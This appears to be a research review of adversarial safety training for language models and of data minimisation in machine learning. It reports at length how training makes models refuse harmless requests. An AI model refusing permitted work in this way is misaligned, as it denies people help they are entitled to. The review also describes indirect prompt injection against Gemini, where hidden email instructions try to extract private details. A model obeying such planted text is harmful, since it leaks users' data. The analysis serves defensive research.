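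An easy set of harmless requests can be almost as misleading. Qwen2.5-14B trained with MixAT answered 90 per cent of 40 simple questions phrased like harmful ones, but only 40.4 per cent on XSTest.

The break-even formula can compare the methods on requests that sound dangerous. Suppose a share p of these requests are actually harmful, and their senders try every attack. On Zephyr-7B, MixAT reduces compliance with the harmless requests by 24.8 points and the attack success rate by 85 points, so it responds correctly more often than the undefended model when p exceeds about 23 per cent. For R2D2, the threshold is about 74 per cent. A harmful answer can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal, and weighting the errors accordingly would lower both thresholds.

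*MIXAT* claims the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, but this is doubtful for Llama3-8B. The published LAT model stops fewer attacks than MixAT, but it answers 23.6 percentage points more of the harmless requests and scores nearly 12 points higher on MT-Bench. By the same calculation, it responds correctly more often than MixAT unless more than about 61 per cent of the dangerous-sounding requests are attacks. However, LAT seems hard to reproduce. When MixAT's developers retrained it on Llama3-8B with the public code, at least one attack succeeded on 67.5 per cent of requests, compared with 40 per cent for the published model. One retrained version on Zephyr-7B scored 22.9 per cent on MMLU, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

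The 15 per cent for Zephyr-7B comes from only 40 harmful requests, so its margin of error runs from about 7 to 29 per cent. The result still looks sound, because on a larger set of 240 requests, tested without optimised strings, at least one attempt worked on 6.7 per cent with MixAT and 56.2 per cent with CAT. MixAT worked less well on Mistral-7B, where at least one attempt still worked on 52.5 per cent of requests and compliance with XSTest fell from 99.2 to 55.2 per cent.

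The figure for over-refusal is much less stable. Three MixAT training runs of Zephyr-7B, each with a different random seed, gave the same attack result, 12.5 per cent, but XSTest compliance was 88.4, 74.0 and 62.8 per cent. The choice of 250 prompts gives a margin of error of only about five points, so the training runs really did differ. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how much over-refusal a method causes. A developer could train several versions, at about $11 each, and keep the one that refuses least, provided that a fresh set of prompts confirms the choice.

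The share of reworded requests in training might also matter, but XSTest compliance varied between 41 and 94 per cent across the ten shares tested, with no clear trend, and each share had only one run. When every perturbation started from a reworded request, compliance was 93.6 per cent and at least one attempt worked on only 12.5 per cent of harmful requests. If that result held, the defence would barely reduce performance. Perhaps the model became less suspicious of short, blunt questions, like those in XSTest, because it never trained on short, blunt harmful requests. It also answered 7.5 per cent of the harmful requests when they were undisguised.

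Generating new attacks as the model learns was important, as it is for images. When training used fixed attacks generated from the original model, the share of requests for which at least one attack attempt succeeded rose from 15 to 25 per cent on Zephyr-7B and from 25 to 55 per cent on Llama3-8B, but Llama3-8B answered 56 per cent of XSTest instead of 40.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

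Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a running program. The request shares its wording with violent ones. Training a model to refuse a harmful request x also changes its answer to another request x′, and Lu and colleagues give an approximate rule for the change:

$$\Delta P(\text{refusal}\mid x')\ \propto\ K(x',x)$$

K measures how similarly the model's responses to requests x and x′ depend on its parameters. If K is large, training the model to refuse x also makes it more likely to refuse x′. Lu and colleagues estimated K for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless requests that sound harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. It was high between the first two groups and hardly changed during safety training. The training therefore made the model more likely to refuse requests in both groups, because nothing in it taught the model to tell them apart.

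Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found a similar overlap using a different method. They trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from ordinary requests, using only the numbers inside a language model. The classifiers did this well but tended to label harmless requests that sound dangerous as harmful. In their tests on Llama3-8B, one existing defence cut the attack success rate to 5.46 per cent but also refused 75.96 per cent of such harmless requests.

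A controlled experiment suggests that the attacks in the training data cause most of this refusal. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had Llama-3-8B answer 5,000 harmful requests, disguised by role-play and similar framing, 64 times each. Three other models voted on whether each answer was harmful. Of the requests, 2,388 produced harmful answers on some attempts but not others. Gupta and colleagues ranked these by how often they worked and trained the model on the hardest half, pairing each request with one of the model's own safe answers. They also trained one model on a random half and another on the same number of ordinary harmless requests.

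They then repeated the training with one harmless request mixed in for each attack. The harmless requests had the same elaborate framing as the attacks, and each came with an answer in which the model had complied. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two columns for disguised harmless requests use requests from different collections.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Refusal, disguised harmless (1) | Refusal, disguised harmless (2) | Refusal, plain harmless |
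|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.2% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 80.4% | 32.0% |
| Random attacks | 3.1% | 78.6% | 74.3% | 35.7% |
| Hardest attacks, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 39.8% | 16.7% |

Training on attacks alone made the model refuse 74 to 84 per cent of disguised harmless requests and about a third of plain ones. Extra training on harmless requests also raised refusal, but by at most 10 points. In a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, training on the hardest attacks raised refusal to 90 and 94 per cent on the two collections of disguised harmless requests. It raised refusal of plain harmless requests from 5.1 to 55.1 per cent.

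In the 8B model, mixing in disguised harmless requests undid about a third to two-fifths of this refusal when training used the hardest attacks, and about half or more when it used random ones. The attack success rate rose by 3.0 and 4.8 points respectively. The smaller model still refused 52 to 72 per cent after mixing. Gupta and colleagues describe the safety results as still well below the original model's on all three attack tests, but one test contradicts this. The original 8B model's attack success rate on that test was 3.2 per cent, compared with 2.9 after mixed training on the hardest attacks and 4.4 after mixed training on random ones.

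The original model already resisted nearly nine in ten of the main test's attacks, so it had little room to improve. A model trained on the hardest attacks alone gives more correct responses than the original only if more than about 87 per cent of disguised requests are harmful. Mixed training on random attacks lowers this threshold to about 68 per cent. Both thresholds are probably a little low, because Gupta and colleagues tested the trained models on a fixed collection of attacks and didn't search for new ones against each model.

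### Comparing one model with another

A different kind of evidence seems to contradict a trade-off. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with public parameters and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). Their results for four of the models show how widely the combinations of over-refusal and harmful compliance vary.

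| Model | Refuses harmless requests | Answers harmful requests unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The comparison shows that refusing many requests doesn't make a model safe. Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. The comparison also shows that a model can do well on both measures, at least when nobody is searching for attacks against it.

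Comparing the 21 models doesn't show a developer how adversarial training will change any one model, because they differ in size, language, training data and how carefully they were made. In an invented example, one firm's training raises its model's over-refusal from 2 to 8 per cent and cuts harmful compliance from 4 to 1 per cent. A less careful firm's training raises over-refusal from 10 to 30 per cent and cuts harmful compliance from 20 to 8 per cent. Both models become safer but refuse more harmless requests. Yet if only the finished models are compared, the one that refuses more is also less safe. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the same model before and after training.

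The sample of 21 is also small, so the correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.46 and 0.41. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the two language models they used as judges agreed closely about refusals but much less about which answers were harmful.

The same caution applies to system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models. A finished model's refusal rate can help a buyer compare products on the same test, but it doesn't show how much of the refusal came from adversarial training.

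Over-refusal can affect some groups of people more than others, much as the loss of accuracy in image classifiers varies between classes. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61 per cent of harmless prompts in one collection, but 16.32 per cent of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52 per cent of those that mentioned Latinos. Llama-3-8B also refused to reply to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

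### Teaching Gemini to ignore planted instructions

Google's Gemini language models can read a user's emails and calendar and take actions such as sending a message. An attacker can send the user an email containing hidden instructions, for example to forward private details. If the user then asks for a summary of new emails, the model may follow those instructions. Refusing to summarise the emails would be safe but unhelpful, so the model should write the summary and ignore the hidden instructions.

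Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to do this:

1. They created varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private information.
2. Automated attacks searched for planted instructions that worked, and then produced thousands more.
3. For each one, they obtained a good response by adding a warning to the model's input, and kept only responses that carried out the user's request.
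4. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an example to copy.

The table shows how often attacks extracted a passport number, with new attacks for each model. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
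|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (rewrites in ordinary language) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (ordinary language) | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking text) | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Averaged over the six cases, the attack success rate fell from about 89 to 42 per cent. Attacks using random-looking text almost stopped working, but the best attack on the calendar tool still succeeded nearly every time. Testing only with old attacks would have made the training look far more effective, since the success rate of a set built against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92 to 18 per cent.

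Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training need not noticeably harm a model's other abilities if developers make a concerted effort. As evidence, they cite Gemini 2.5's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of different models. This matched other leading models at the time, but without a score for a version of Gemini 2.5 that wasn't adversarially trained, it doesn't show how much the training reduced the model's abilities. Comparing it with Gemini 2.0 doesn't help much, because Gemini 2.5 was much more capable for other reasons, which could hide a modest loss. An LMArena score also reveals little about the mistake that this training seems most likely to cause, which is ignoring legitimate instructions. For example, if a user asks the model to work through a to-do list that a colleague has emailed, the model might mistake the list for a planted instruction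 and ignore it.

Still, the loss could plausibly be smaller than for MixAT or R2D2, because the training responses did the user's task and stayed close to what the model would have written anyway. Training on a fixed refusal sentence does much less to preserve a model's usefulness.

In the hardest case, the warning, which asks the model not to expose private information, protected better on its own than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded against the calendar tool 10.8 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5, which also had the training. The warning has a more obvious drawback, which is that some users want the model to share private details with someone they trust, such as a passport number with a travel agent.

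### Remedies for over-refusal

Adding a few harmless examples to the training data may not be enough to stop a model refusing harmless requests. Lu and colleagues added harmless XSTest requests to about 21,000 other examples, and Llama-3-8B still answered only 59 per cent of the requests in OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. Gupta and colleagues got a much larger effect with one harmless example for every attack. The amount of harmless data probably matters, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

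Lu and colleagues got better results by using the same harmless requests before safety training instead of during it. In this earlier stage, a loss pushes the model's representations of harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones apart at a middle layer, while the later layers stay fixed. Ordinary safety training then causes fewer refusals of the harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, compliance with OR-Bench rose from 59 to 85 per cent. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 93 to 91 per cent, and MMLU from 61 to 59. The score on another knowledge test fell by 6 points, and a judge preferred the new model's answers only 46 per cent of the time.

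The safety training in that experiment was not adversarial. Attackers try to make harmful requests look harmless, so the separation may not hold as well against them.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, worked with a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. They suspected that such models often decide at the start whether to refuse, then reason towards that decision. To get the model to work out which meaning the user intended, they used reinforcement learning with one reward for considering how a request might be harmful and another for a safe final answer. The trained model scored 0.930 on a measure combining resistance to attacks with compliance, compared with 0.892 for training that rewarded only the final answer.

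The combined measure is the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model that refused everything would score 0 on compliance and 1 on resistance, but still 0.71 overall. It is better to look at the two rates separately. Kim and Kumar also averaged the parameters of four training runs, and did the same for the training they compared it with. This is a sensible precaution when over-refusal varies as much between runs as it did for MixAT.

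Developers can also change the strength of a defence after training. MixAT's adapter kept most of its protection, with little loss of usefulness, when scaled to between half and full strength. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, built an adjustable defence without training on any attacks. They trained one adapter on stories and advice that illustrate a set of ethical principles, trained another on similar text without the ethical content, and subtracted the second from the first. The share of multi-turn attacks that a 4-billion-parameter model withstood rose by about 30 percentage points.

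At normal strength, this defence and a similar one raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, but the model did worse at writing code and using tools. A provider could keep the adapter weak for most users and strengthen it when a conversation looks suspicious. Harmless users whose conversations look suspicious would then experience most of the over-refusal and loss in performance.

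## Collecting fewer attributes and records for a prediction model

The accuracy lost to data minimisation depends on how much the discarded data could have told the model that the remaining data doesn't. In many tables of personal records, the answer is very little. An organisation can check this on its own data in four steps:

1. State what the model is for, and choose a measure of how well it does that.
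2. Set the largest acceptable drop in the measure.
3. Remove or coarsen data until the drop reaches that limit.
4. Attack the reduced data to see whether privacy has improved.

The purpose needs to be specific. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash and colleagues, 2020) points out that "improving user experience" is generally too vague to count as a purpose under the GDPR, and proposes tying the purpose to a performance measure. For example, a bank predicting which customers will accept an offer made by phone could use the share of calls whose outcome the model predicts correctly. No formula can determine how large a drop in this measure is acceptable, because that depends on a judgement about how much harm a wrong prediction does.

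### The smallest table that still works

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, write the third step as an optimisation problem. The data is a table X with one row per person and one column per attribute, and Y is the list of correct answers. B is a grid of the same shape as X that marks each value as kept or removed:

$$\min_{B}\ \|B\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\hat{\theta};X,Y)-J(\theta^{*};X,Y)\le\alpha$$

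Here ‖B‖₁ is the number of values kept and J is the average loss. Training on the complete table gives the parameters θ\*, and training on the reduced table gives θ̂. The solution is the smallest set of retained values for which the loss with θ̂ is at most α above the loss with θ\*, both measured on complete records.

Finding the smallest sufficient set of values exactly is impractical because there are too many selections to test. A table of only 100 people with 16 attributes allows 2¹⁶⁰⁰ selections, and each would need its own training run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore fix the number of values to keep and look for the selection that gives the best model. They can repeat this with different numbers to find the smallest that stays within the permitted drop in performance.

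They tried three ways of searching for values to remove. One uses calculus to estimate how much each removal would change the loss, which avoids retraining but becomes unreliable when most of the table is removed. Another trains models on many random selections and compares the average loss with and without each value. The third, an evolutionary search, starts from random selections, combines the best ones, swaps a few values in and out, and retrains the model each time. It makes the fewest assumptions but needs the most computing.

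The evolutionary search did best on records from a bank's telephone sales campaign. Keeping 18.75 per cent of the values lowered accuracy by 2 points, and keeping 6.25 per cent lowered it by 5. The dataset covers 11,162 customers, but Ganesh and colleagues trained on only a quarter of them, about 2,790, and used the rest for testing and simulating attacks.

These percentages are exactly three-sixteenths and one-sixteenth. If the bank holds 16 attributes per customer, the training table would shrink from about 44,600 values to 8,400 or 2,800, an average of three values or one per customer. The number 16 is inferred from the fractions, which might instead reflect the levels of reduction tested in the search. The number of values kept can also vary by customer, with six for one and none for another.

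A bank that really held so little data should expect a larger loss than the experiment shows, for three reasons. The reduced table still records how every call ended, which is the outcome the model learns to predict. The model also makes its predictions from complete records, so new customers would have to supply all their details. And the training program fills each gap with an estimate based on what remains in the row, using averages and correlations from the complete records of about 5,600 other customers.

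It is also hard to tell from the experiment which values are necessary. Ganesh and colleagues ran the evolutionary search five times, keeping a quarter of the values each time, and no two of the resulting tables overlapped by more than 25.51 per cent. If that figure is the share of retained values that two tables have in common, it is close to chance, since two random quarters of a table share 25 per cent of their values on average. A bank could therefore show that a quarter of its values is enough, but it would struggle to justify keeping any particular quarter.

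### Attributes, records or individual values

Choosing values person by person reduced the data most for a given loss of accuracy, but simpler methods also removed a lot of data. Ganesh and colleagues tested dropping the attributes least correlated with the answer, random records, and random values. Dropping attributes worked well on small pictures of handwritten digits, where each pixel is an attribute, because the pixels around the edge are nearly always blank.

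The methods differ more in how well they protect the privacy of the people in the data. To measure the risk of re-identification, Ganesh and colleagues gave an attacker each person's complete record and had it rank the reduced records by how well they matched. The attacker scores 1 if the right record comes first, 0.5 if second and 0.25 if fourth.

| What goes | What new customers must supply | Risk of re-identification |
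|---|---|---|
| The same attributes for everyone | Only the remaining attributes | Stays high if a remaining attribute is distinctive |
| Whole records | Everything | Falls roughly in line with the number of records |
| Different values for each person | Everything | Can stay high after most values have gone |

For the digits, the score stayed close to 1 under most methods even when only about a fifth of the values remained. A picture has so many pixels that a small selection still identifies it. The test is rather severe, however, because an attacker who already has someone's complete record learns little from finding the reduced version, except the outcome of the call or that the person is in the dataset.

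Dropping attributes is probably the best starting point for most organisations despite its weaker results, because new customers don't have to provide the dropped information. The other two methods collect the data first and remove it later.

### Filling in what has gone

Attackers can sometimes infer removed values from those that remain. For instance, if a bank record keeps only the occupation "student", an attacker can infer that the customer is probably young and unmarried.

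Ganesh and colleagues tested this by letting an attacker fill the gaps in the reduced tables with the same statistical method, averages and correlations that had filled them for training. The attacker recovered much of the missing information. Many of the digits were still recoverable with half the pixels removed, and some risk remained in both datasets even after the most extreme reduction. The correlations that keep the model accurate also help the attacker, so a small loss of accuracy is no evidence that privacy has improved and, if anything, suggests that the removed values are easy to guess.

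Their measure probably overstates how much the retained values reveal. It scores each reconstructed record as e⁻ᵈ, where d is the distance from the true record, so a perfect copy scores 1 and a guess at distance 1 scores 0.37. An attacker who had never seen a person's record and guessed the average customer's values would also score above zero, so the risk to the customer depends on how far the attacker improves on that guess.

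Ganesh and colleagues changed the selection by giving each attribute a privacy score and combining it with the result of the ordinary search. The score is lower for attributes that take many different values (like a phone number) or correlate strongly with the others. On the digits, this change cut the risk of re-identification by more than half for the same loss of accuracy, but made reconstruction only slightly harder. It brought no similar benefit on a set of employment records, which Ganesh and colleagues attribute to the weight given to the privacy score.

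### Coarser values

An organisation can also keep an attribute but ask for less detail. One tax agency recorded the citizenship of childcare benefit applicants to detect fraud, when knowing whether they were residents would have worked as well. *From Principle to Practice* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2023) cites this case, which led to a fine of €2.75 million. The paper also mentions the Norwegian tax authority, which reported using only 30 of the 500 variables it had considered for detecting errors.

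Their own method chooses the categories from a small, well-protected sample of full records. The organisation then asks everyone, including new customers, only for the coarser values. It never holds most people's exact ages, so nobody can steal them from it.

A decision tree picks the categories. It repeatedly splits the sample in two, for instance into people under 20 and people aged 20 or over, and prefers splits that produce groups with a low score:

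$$(1-w)\,G_{\text{answer}}+w\,\big(1-G_{\text{personal}}\big)$$

G measures how mixed a group is, from 0 if everyone has the same value to 1 if all possible values are equally common. G_answer is G for the answer the model has to predict, and G_personal is the average G over the personal attributes. A good group therefore has similar answers but varied personal attributes. The weight w (α in the original) sets how much privacy counts.

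Suppose w is 0.7, the model predicts employment, and sex is the only personal attribute. A group in which 90 per cent have jobs and half are men scores 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.11. A second group, in which 95 per cent have jobs and 80 per cent are men, scores 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.31. The second group predicts employment better, but the first is the better choice for the tree because its score is lower. When the tree is complete, every threshold it has used for an attribute becomes a boundary between categories.

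The main example uses US census records with 16 attributes and 196 possible values in total. The tree grouped these values into 34 categories, and the error in predicting employment rose by only 1 percentage point. Everyone aged 20 to 63 fell into one category, and 24 levels of education became roughly five. Ten attributes, including race and ancestry, had only one category each, so there was no need to ask about them.

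An attacker who saw the coarse records got 23 per cent of the personal attributes wrong, compared with none for the full records. Always guessing the most common value would get 27.5 per cent wrong, so the coarse records reduced the attacker's error by only 4.5 percentage points. For sex, the attacker was wrong 48 per cent of the time, hardly better than random guessing.

Some people remain exposed despite these averages. With similar settings that produced 33 categories, 44 of the 223,531 people had a combination of answers that nobody else shared. Raising the weight on privacy from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced this number to ten. An organisation should also avoid changing its categories often. If one stolen dataset puts a customer's age at 20 to 29 and a later one at 25 to 34, the thief can work out that the customer was between 25 and 29, allowing for the time between the thefts.

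Choosing the categories takes little data. On the employment records, a sample of 3 per cent of the full dataset gave almost the same results as a much larger sample. In a later review, Staab and colleagues caution that tests like these use particular attacks, and it is unclear how close those come to the best possible attack. As with robust accuracy, a weak attack makes the protection look better than it is.

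### Recommendations for the average user

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, rely on long histories of behaviour. Biega and colleagues tested how much of that history two common methods need, using film ratings from about 2,500 people with at least 45 ratings each. The system used all the ratings from 70 per cent of these people. For the rest, it used only a few ratings to predict others.

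One method, nearest neighbours, averages the ratings of people with similar tastes. The other, matrix factorisation, combines a film's popularity and how generously a user tends to rate with a compact description of that user's taste. The table shows the typical error (root mean square error) in predicting ratings of 0.5 to 5 stars when the ratings to keep were chosen at random.

| Ratings kept per user | Share withheld | Error, nearest neighbours | Error, matrix factorisation |
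|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | 0% | 0.915 | 0.818 |

Withholding 79 per cent of the ratings raised the error by about 5 per cent for nearest neighbours and about 1 per cent for matrix factorisation. The choice of method mattered more than the amount of data. Matrix factorisation with one rating per user was more accurate than nearest neighbours with all of them. A company that switched from nearest neighbours to matrix factorisation could therefore discard nearly all of these users' ratings and still make better predictions, but it would need full histories from the other 70 per cent of users.

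The small loss may also mean that the better method makes little use of personal taste. Within the margin of error, it ranked films no worse with one rating than with all of them. When Biega and colleagues removed the terms for general popularity and generosity, withholding data did more harm.

Some ways of choosing which ratings to keep did worse than choosing at random. With matrix factorisation, keeping only a user's favourite film gave an error of 0.886, but keeping their 15 favourites raised it to 0.999, presumably because those ratings showed only what the user liked.

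Biega and colleagues distinguish two standards for an acceptable performance loss, one limiting the average loss and the other limiting the loss for every user. The recommender could meet the first much more easily. The overall spread of errors looked similar with full and reduced data, but individual users' errors changed, and some users got substantially worse predictions.

It was hard to tell in advance which users would lose the most accuracy. With nearest neighbours and three ratings per user, characteristics such as the number of ratings and the variety of films explained at most about 10 per cent of the differences in loss. In Biega and colleagues' data, the loss tended to be larger for users whose predictions had been accurate, although the researchers suggest that users whom the system already serves badly suffer most. Chance may explain part of the larger loss, since users with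 unusually lucky predictions are likely to do worse after a change.

Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, apply the stricter standard by letting the amount of data vary between users. For each person, they look for the smallest part I of the history H that meets

$$\frac{R(I)}{R(H)}\ge\eta$$

where R is the quality of the recommendations and η is the share of it that must survive. Their method starts with the full history, tries removing each item, and deletes the one whose loss does least harm. It repeats this until any further deletion would break the limit.

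Leysen and colleagues found that collections of film ratings and music plays could be greatly reduced without a significant loss of performance. How much data could be removed depended on the model, the target and the user. The share was often larger for people with long histories, while some other users' data was hard to minimise, probably because their tastes were complex. The researchers conclude that a universal standard for how much data is necessary would be difficult to implement.

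The method takes a lot of computation, since a history of 100 items could require about 5,000 trial recommendations for one user. The company also has to hold the whole history before it can discover which parts it didn't need, so the method is better suited to deciding what to delete or withhold from a cloud provider than to deciding what to collect.

### Knowing when to stop collecting

To avoid gathering unnecessary data, a collector can track how a model's performance improves as data arrives. *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues, 2021) divides this learning curve into three phases. At first, there is too little data for a useful model. Then error falls at a fairly predictable rate as data is added. Finally, more data hardly helps, and it becomes hard to argue that collecting it is necessary.

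In the middle phase, the error roughly follows a power law, ax⁻ᵇ, where x is the number of ratings collected. Its slope gives a stopping rule. The collector stops when one more rating would reduce the error by less than a threshold t:

$$a\,b\,x^{-b-1}\le t$$

If a is 3, b is 0.1, and the collector wants 100,000 further ratings to reduce the mean squared error by at least 0.02, the threshold is 0.0000002 per rating and collection stops at about 412,000 ratings. Halving the threshold nearly doubles the stopping point, to about 773,000, so the amount of data collected depends heavily on how much improvement the collector considers worthwhile.

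The shape of the fitted curve also affects how much data is collected. A single power law assumes that the improvement of the middle phase will continue, so using one tends to result in collecting too much. Shanmugam and colleagues fit a separate curve to each phase and update all three as data arrives. They tested this on reviews of local businesses by 1,500 people, using the threshold in the example. A rule with access to the complete learning curve would have stopped after collecting 42 per cent of the available data. Their method stopped at 41 per cent, while a single power law stopped at 62 per cent. Another curve, which flattens faster, stopped at 25 per cent, before the improvements had fallen to the threshold.

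The rule worked less well for individual users. More data often made predictions for a given user worse, partly because each user had few ratings to test on and partly because the new data could be unrepresentative. This is also a reason to be cautious about methods that set a separate limit for each user.

Collectors can reduce the total further by asking only for the ratings the model is most uncertain about. When Shanmugam and colleagues tried this, the total fell, but a small group of users supplied most of the data and had less privacy than they would have had under random collection.

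### What advertisers lose

Field evidence from advertising shows a much larger loss in performance when data is removed. Many shops put code on their websites that sends a platform such as Facebook data on what visitors look at and buy. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram, which estimated how well campaigns worked with this "offsite" data and how well they would work without it.

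The median cost of gaining a customer who wouldn't otherwise have bought anything was $38.16. Wernerfelt and colleagues estimate that the median loss of effectiveness would raise this by 31 per cent, to $49.93. Small advertisers would suffer disproportionately. An earlier working paper, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, put the increase at 37 per cent, so its size depends on the sample and the analysis. One of the researchers works for Meta, which has an interest in the result, but random assignment makes the comparison fairly strong evidence.

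Much of the difference between the 31 per cent rise and the bank's 2 points or the census example's 1 point comes from the measure. Suppose a platform can show an advertisement to 10,000 people in a population of a million, and 10,000 people in that population would buy because of it. In this invented campaign, the platform finds 300 of the buyers with tracking data and 230 without it, so the cost per customer rises by 30 per cent. But if we count the choice of audience as a prediction of who will buy, its accuracy over the whole million falls only from 98.06 to 98.05 per cent. When the outcome is rare, accuracy barely changes if the platform finds fewer buyers, because almost all the correct predictions are about people who were never going to buy.

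The kind of data removed also differs. Ganesh and colleagues removed values that the rest of the table could largely replace, and kept every correct answer. Offsite data includes purchases, which many advertisers want the platform to predict, so losing it is more like losing some of the correct answers than losing a few attributes. Researchers working with benchmarks can also search for the data whose removal does least harm, whereas a legal or technical restriction may remove a whole category at once.

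The experiment doesn't show what would happen if every advertiser lost the data at the same time. Advertisers compete for the same space, so prices might fall as campaigns became less effective, which would shift some of the loss from advertisers to the platform.

Some personal data is worth little, even in advertising. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* reports that websites selling advertising space gain most from an identifier that lets advertisers recognise a user. The user's browsing history, which most people consider intrusive, adds little. A publisher could probably stop collecting the history without losing much revenue, but users would remain recognisable as long as it kept the identifier.

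## Leaving documents and personal details out of language-model training data

A bank can remove ages from a table by deleting a column, but someone's age, address or illness can appear in any of the hundreds of millions of web documents that a language model learns from. Developers who want to limit this data either leave out whole documents or find and remove specific words within them.

| What developers remove | How they find it | Usual reason |
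|---|---|---|
| Pages from websites that refuse crawlers | Reading the file in which each site names the crawlers it refuses | Publishers' wishes, often about copyright |
| Personal details inside documents | Search patterns, trained recognisers, human readers | Privacy |
| Text on dangerous subjects | Lists of technical terms, trained classifiers | Preventing misuse |

Only the removal of personal details is data minimisation in the legal sense, because the GDPR principle covers only personal data. Whole documents can be left out for other reasons. A newspaper may refuse crawlers to protect its income, and a research paper on viruses may be excluded as dangerous even if it names nobody except its authors. Experiments that leave out such documents are still useful evidence of how restricting data affects performance, because some of them compare models that differ only in their training text.

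### Websites that refuse crawlers

A crawler is a program that copies web pages. Website owners can list the crawlers they refuse in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on, follows the version of this file in place on the day of the crawl. If an owner began refusing crawlers in 2024, the archive may still hold the site's pages from 2015, so a developer who wants to respect the owner's current wishes has to delete those pages from the training data.

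Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web pages, and deleted documents from sites that, in January 2025, refused crawlers on a list that included those of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This removed 8 per cent of the corpus's tokens (words or pieces of words). The sites that lost the most documents were mainly about news, science and medicine.

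They call the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap. To measure it, they trained two identical models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens, using the full corpus for one and the restricted corpus for the other. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out roughly another 4 per cent. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

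| Test | Score from guessing | Full corpus | Refusals honoured | Also without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 50 | 71.5 | 71.0 | 70.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
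| Average of ten tests | – | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

On average, the model that honoured refusals did 0.3 points better. This lead comes entirely from Winogrande, where it scored 5.3 points higher. It's hard to see why removing newspapers and medical sites would help a model interpret pronouns. On the other nine tests, the restricted model was 0.3 points worse on average. Each corpus had only one training run, so both differences could easily be variation between runs. (The average of 42.6 without news also looks slightly low, since the ten scores behind it average about 42.75.)

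Removing the news publishers made almost no difference, even on questions about political claims and recent changes to facts. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to other sites republishing the articles. Documents that shared a 50-token passage with a *New York Times* article made up 0.354 per cent of the full corpus and 0.267 per cent of the restricted one, so about three-quarters of the overlap remained, for example in blogs that had copied the articles.

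Someone who wants their personal details kept out of a model can't rely on deleting the original page, because copies remain. Honouring refusals may also reduce privacy slightly, because it raised the share of personal blogs in the corpus, and blogs probably contain more about private individuals than science articles do.

### Losses that a small model may not show

A model that scores 32 per cent on MMLU has few points to lose, because guessing among the four options would score about 25 per cent. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know, it needs to know only about 9 per cent of the answers to score 32, and forgetting a tenth of what it knows would lower its score by 0.7 points. The same proportional loss would be 5.6 points for Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 81.1 per cent before MixAT's adversarial training. On CommonsenseQA, all three of Fan and colleagues' models score about what guessing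 would give, so the test can't detect a loss.

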